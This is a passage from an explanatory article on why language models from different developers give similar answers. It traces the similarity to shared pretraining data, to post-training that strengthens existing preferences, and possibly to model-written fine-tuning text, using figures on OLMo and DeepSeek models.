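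Overlapping pretraining data is a plausible source of the preference. Word predictions pass through the same phases on different corpora, and Parikh found that base models already favour many of the answers that assistants give. For each category, he took the six or so most common answers and checked which one each of four base models assigned the highest probability. That answer was the assistants' favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency alone doesn't explain this preference, because the favourite was the most frequent word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

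Post-training then strengthens existing preferences. The 32-billion-parameter base model of OLMo 3.1 gave the assistants' most common answer 23% of the time, which rose to 54% after fine-tuning on example answers. Later stages changed little. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer the request at all, but strengthening a shared preference can still make models from different developers much more alike. If two models each answer "oak" 40% of the time, both will do so in 16% of paired trials. If post-training raises each model's rate to 95%, both will do so in 90% of them.

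Post-training can also make a model less conventional. DeepSeek's V3.2 descends from the same base model as V3-0324, without a separate pretraining run, but it scored 3.23 bits in the census, the third-highest score, while V3-0324 scored 1.61. Most of the gap came from V3.2 sampling more widely, and the gap shrank when the models gave their most probable answers. Models from different developers are therefore alike partly because the developers have made similar choices in post-training.

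The role of model-written text is the hardest to judge. In the forum discussion *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, a user reports that OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all told the same joke about atoms making everything up. Participants suggested that later models learn how a chatbot answers from replies people publish online, that developers train on each other's outputs, or that human raters everywhere like the same jokes. Nobody in the discussion tested these ideas. When the user asked each model for five more jokes, only one joke appeared in more than one list, so the models' first jokes overlapped more than their later ones.

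In 199 attempts to pick a word, OLMo's 32-billion-parameter base model never chose "serendipity", but after fine-tuning it chose the word 14% of the time. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain the word. In some of them, a simulated tool for choosing random words returns it more often than any other. If a language model invented the tool's output, OLMo may have picked up that model's preference for the word, but Parikh did not retrain OLMo without those examples to test this.
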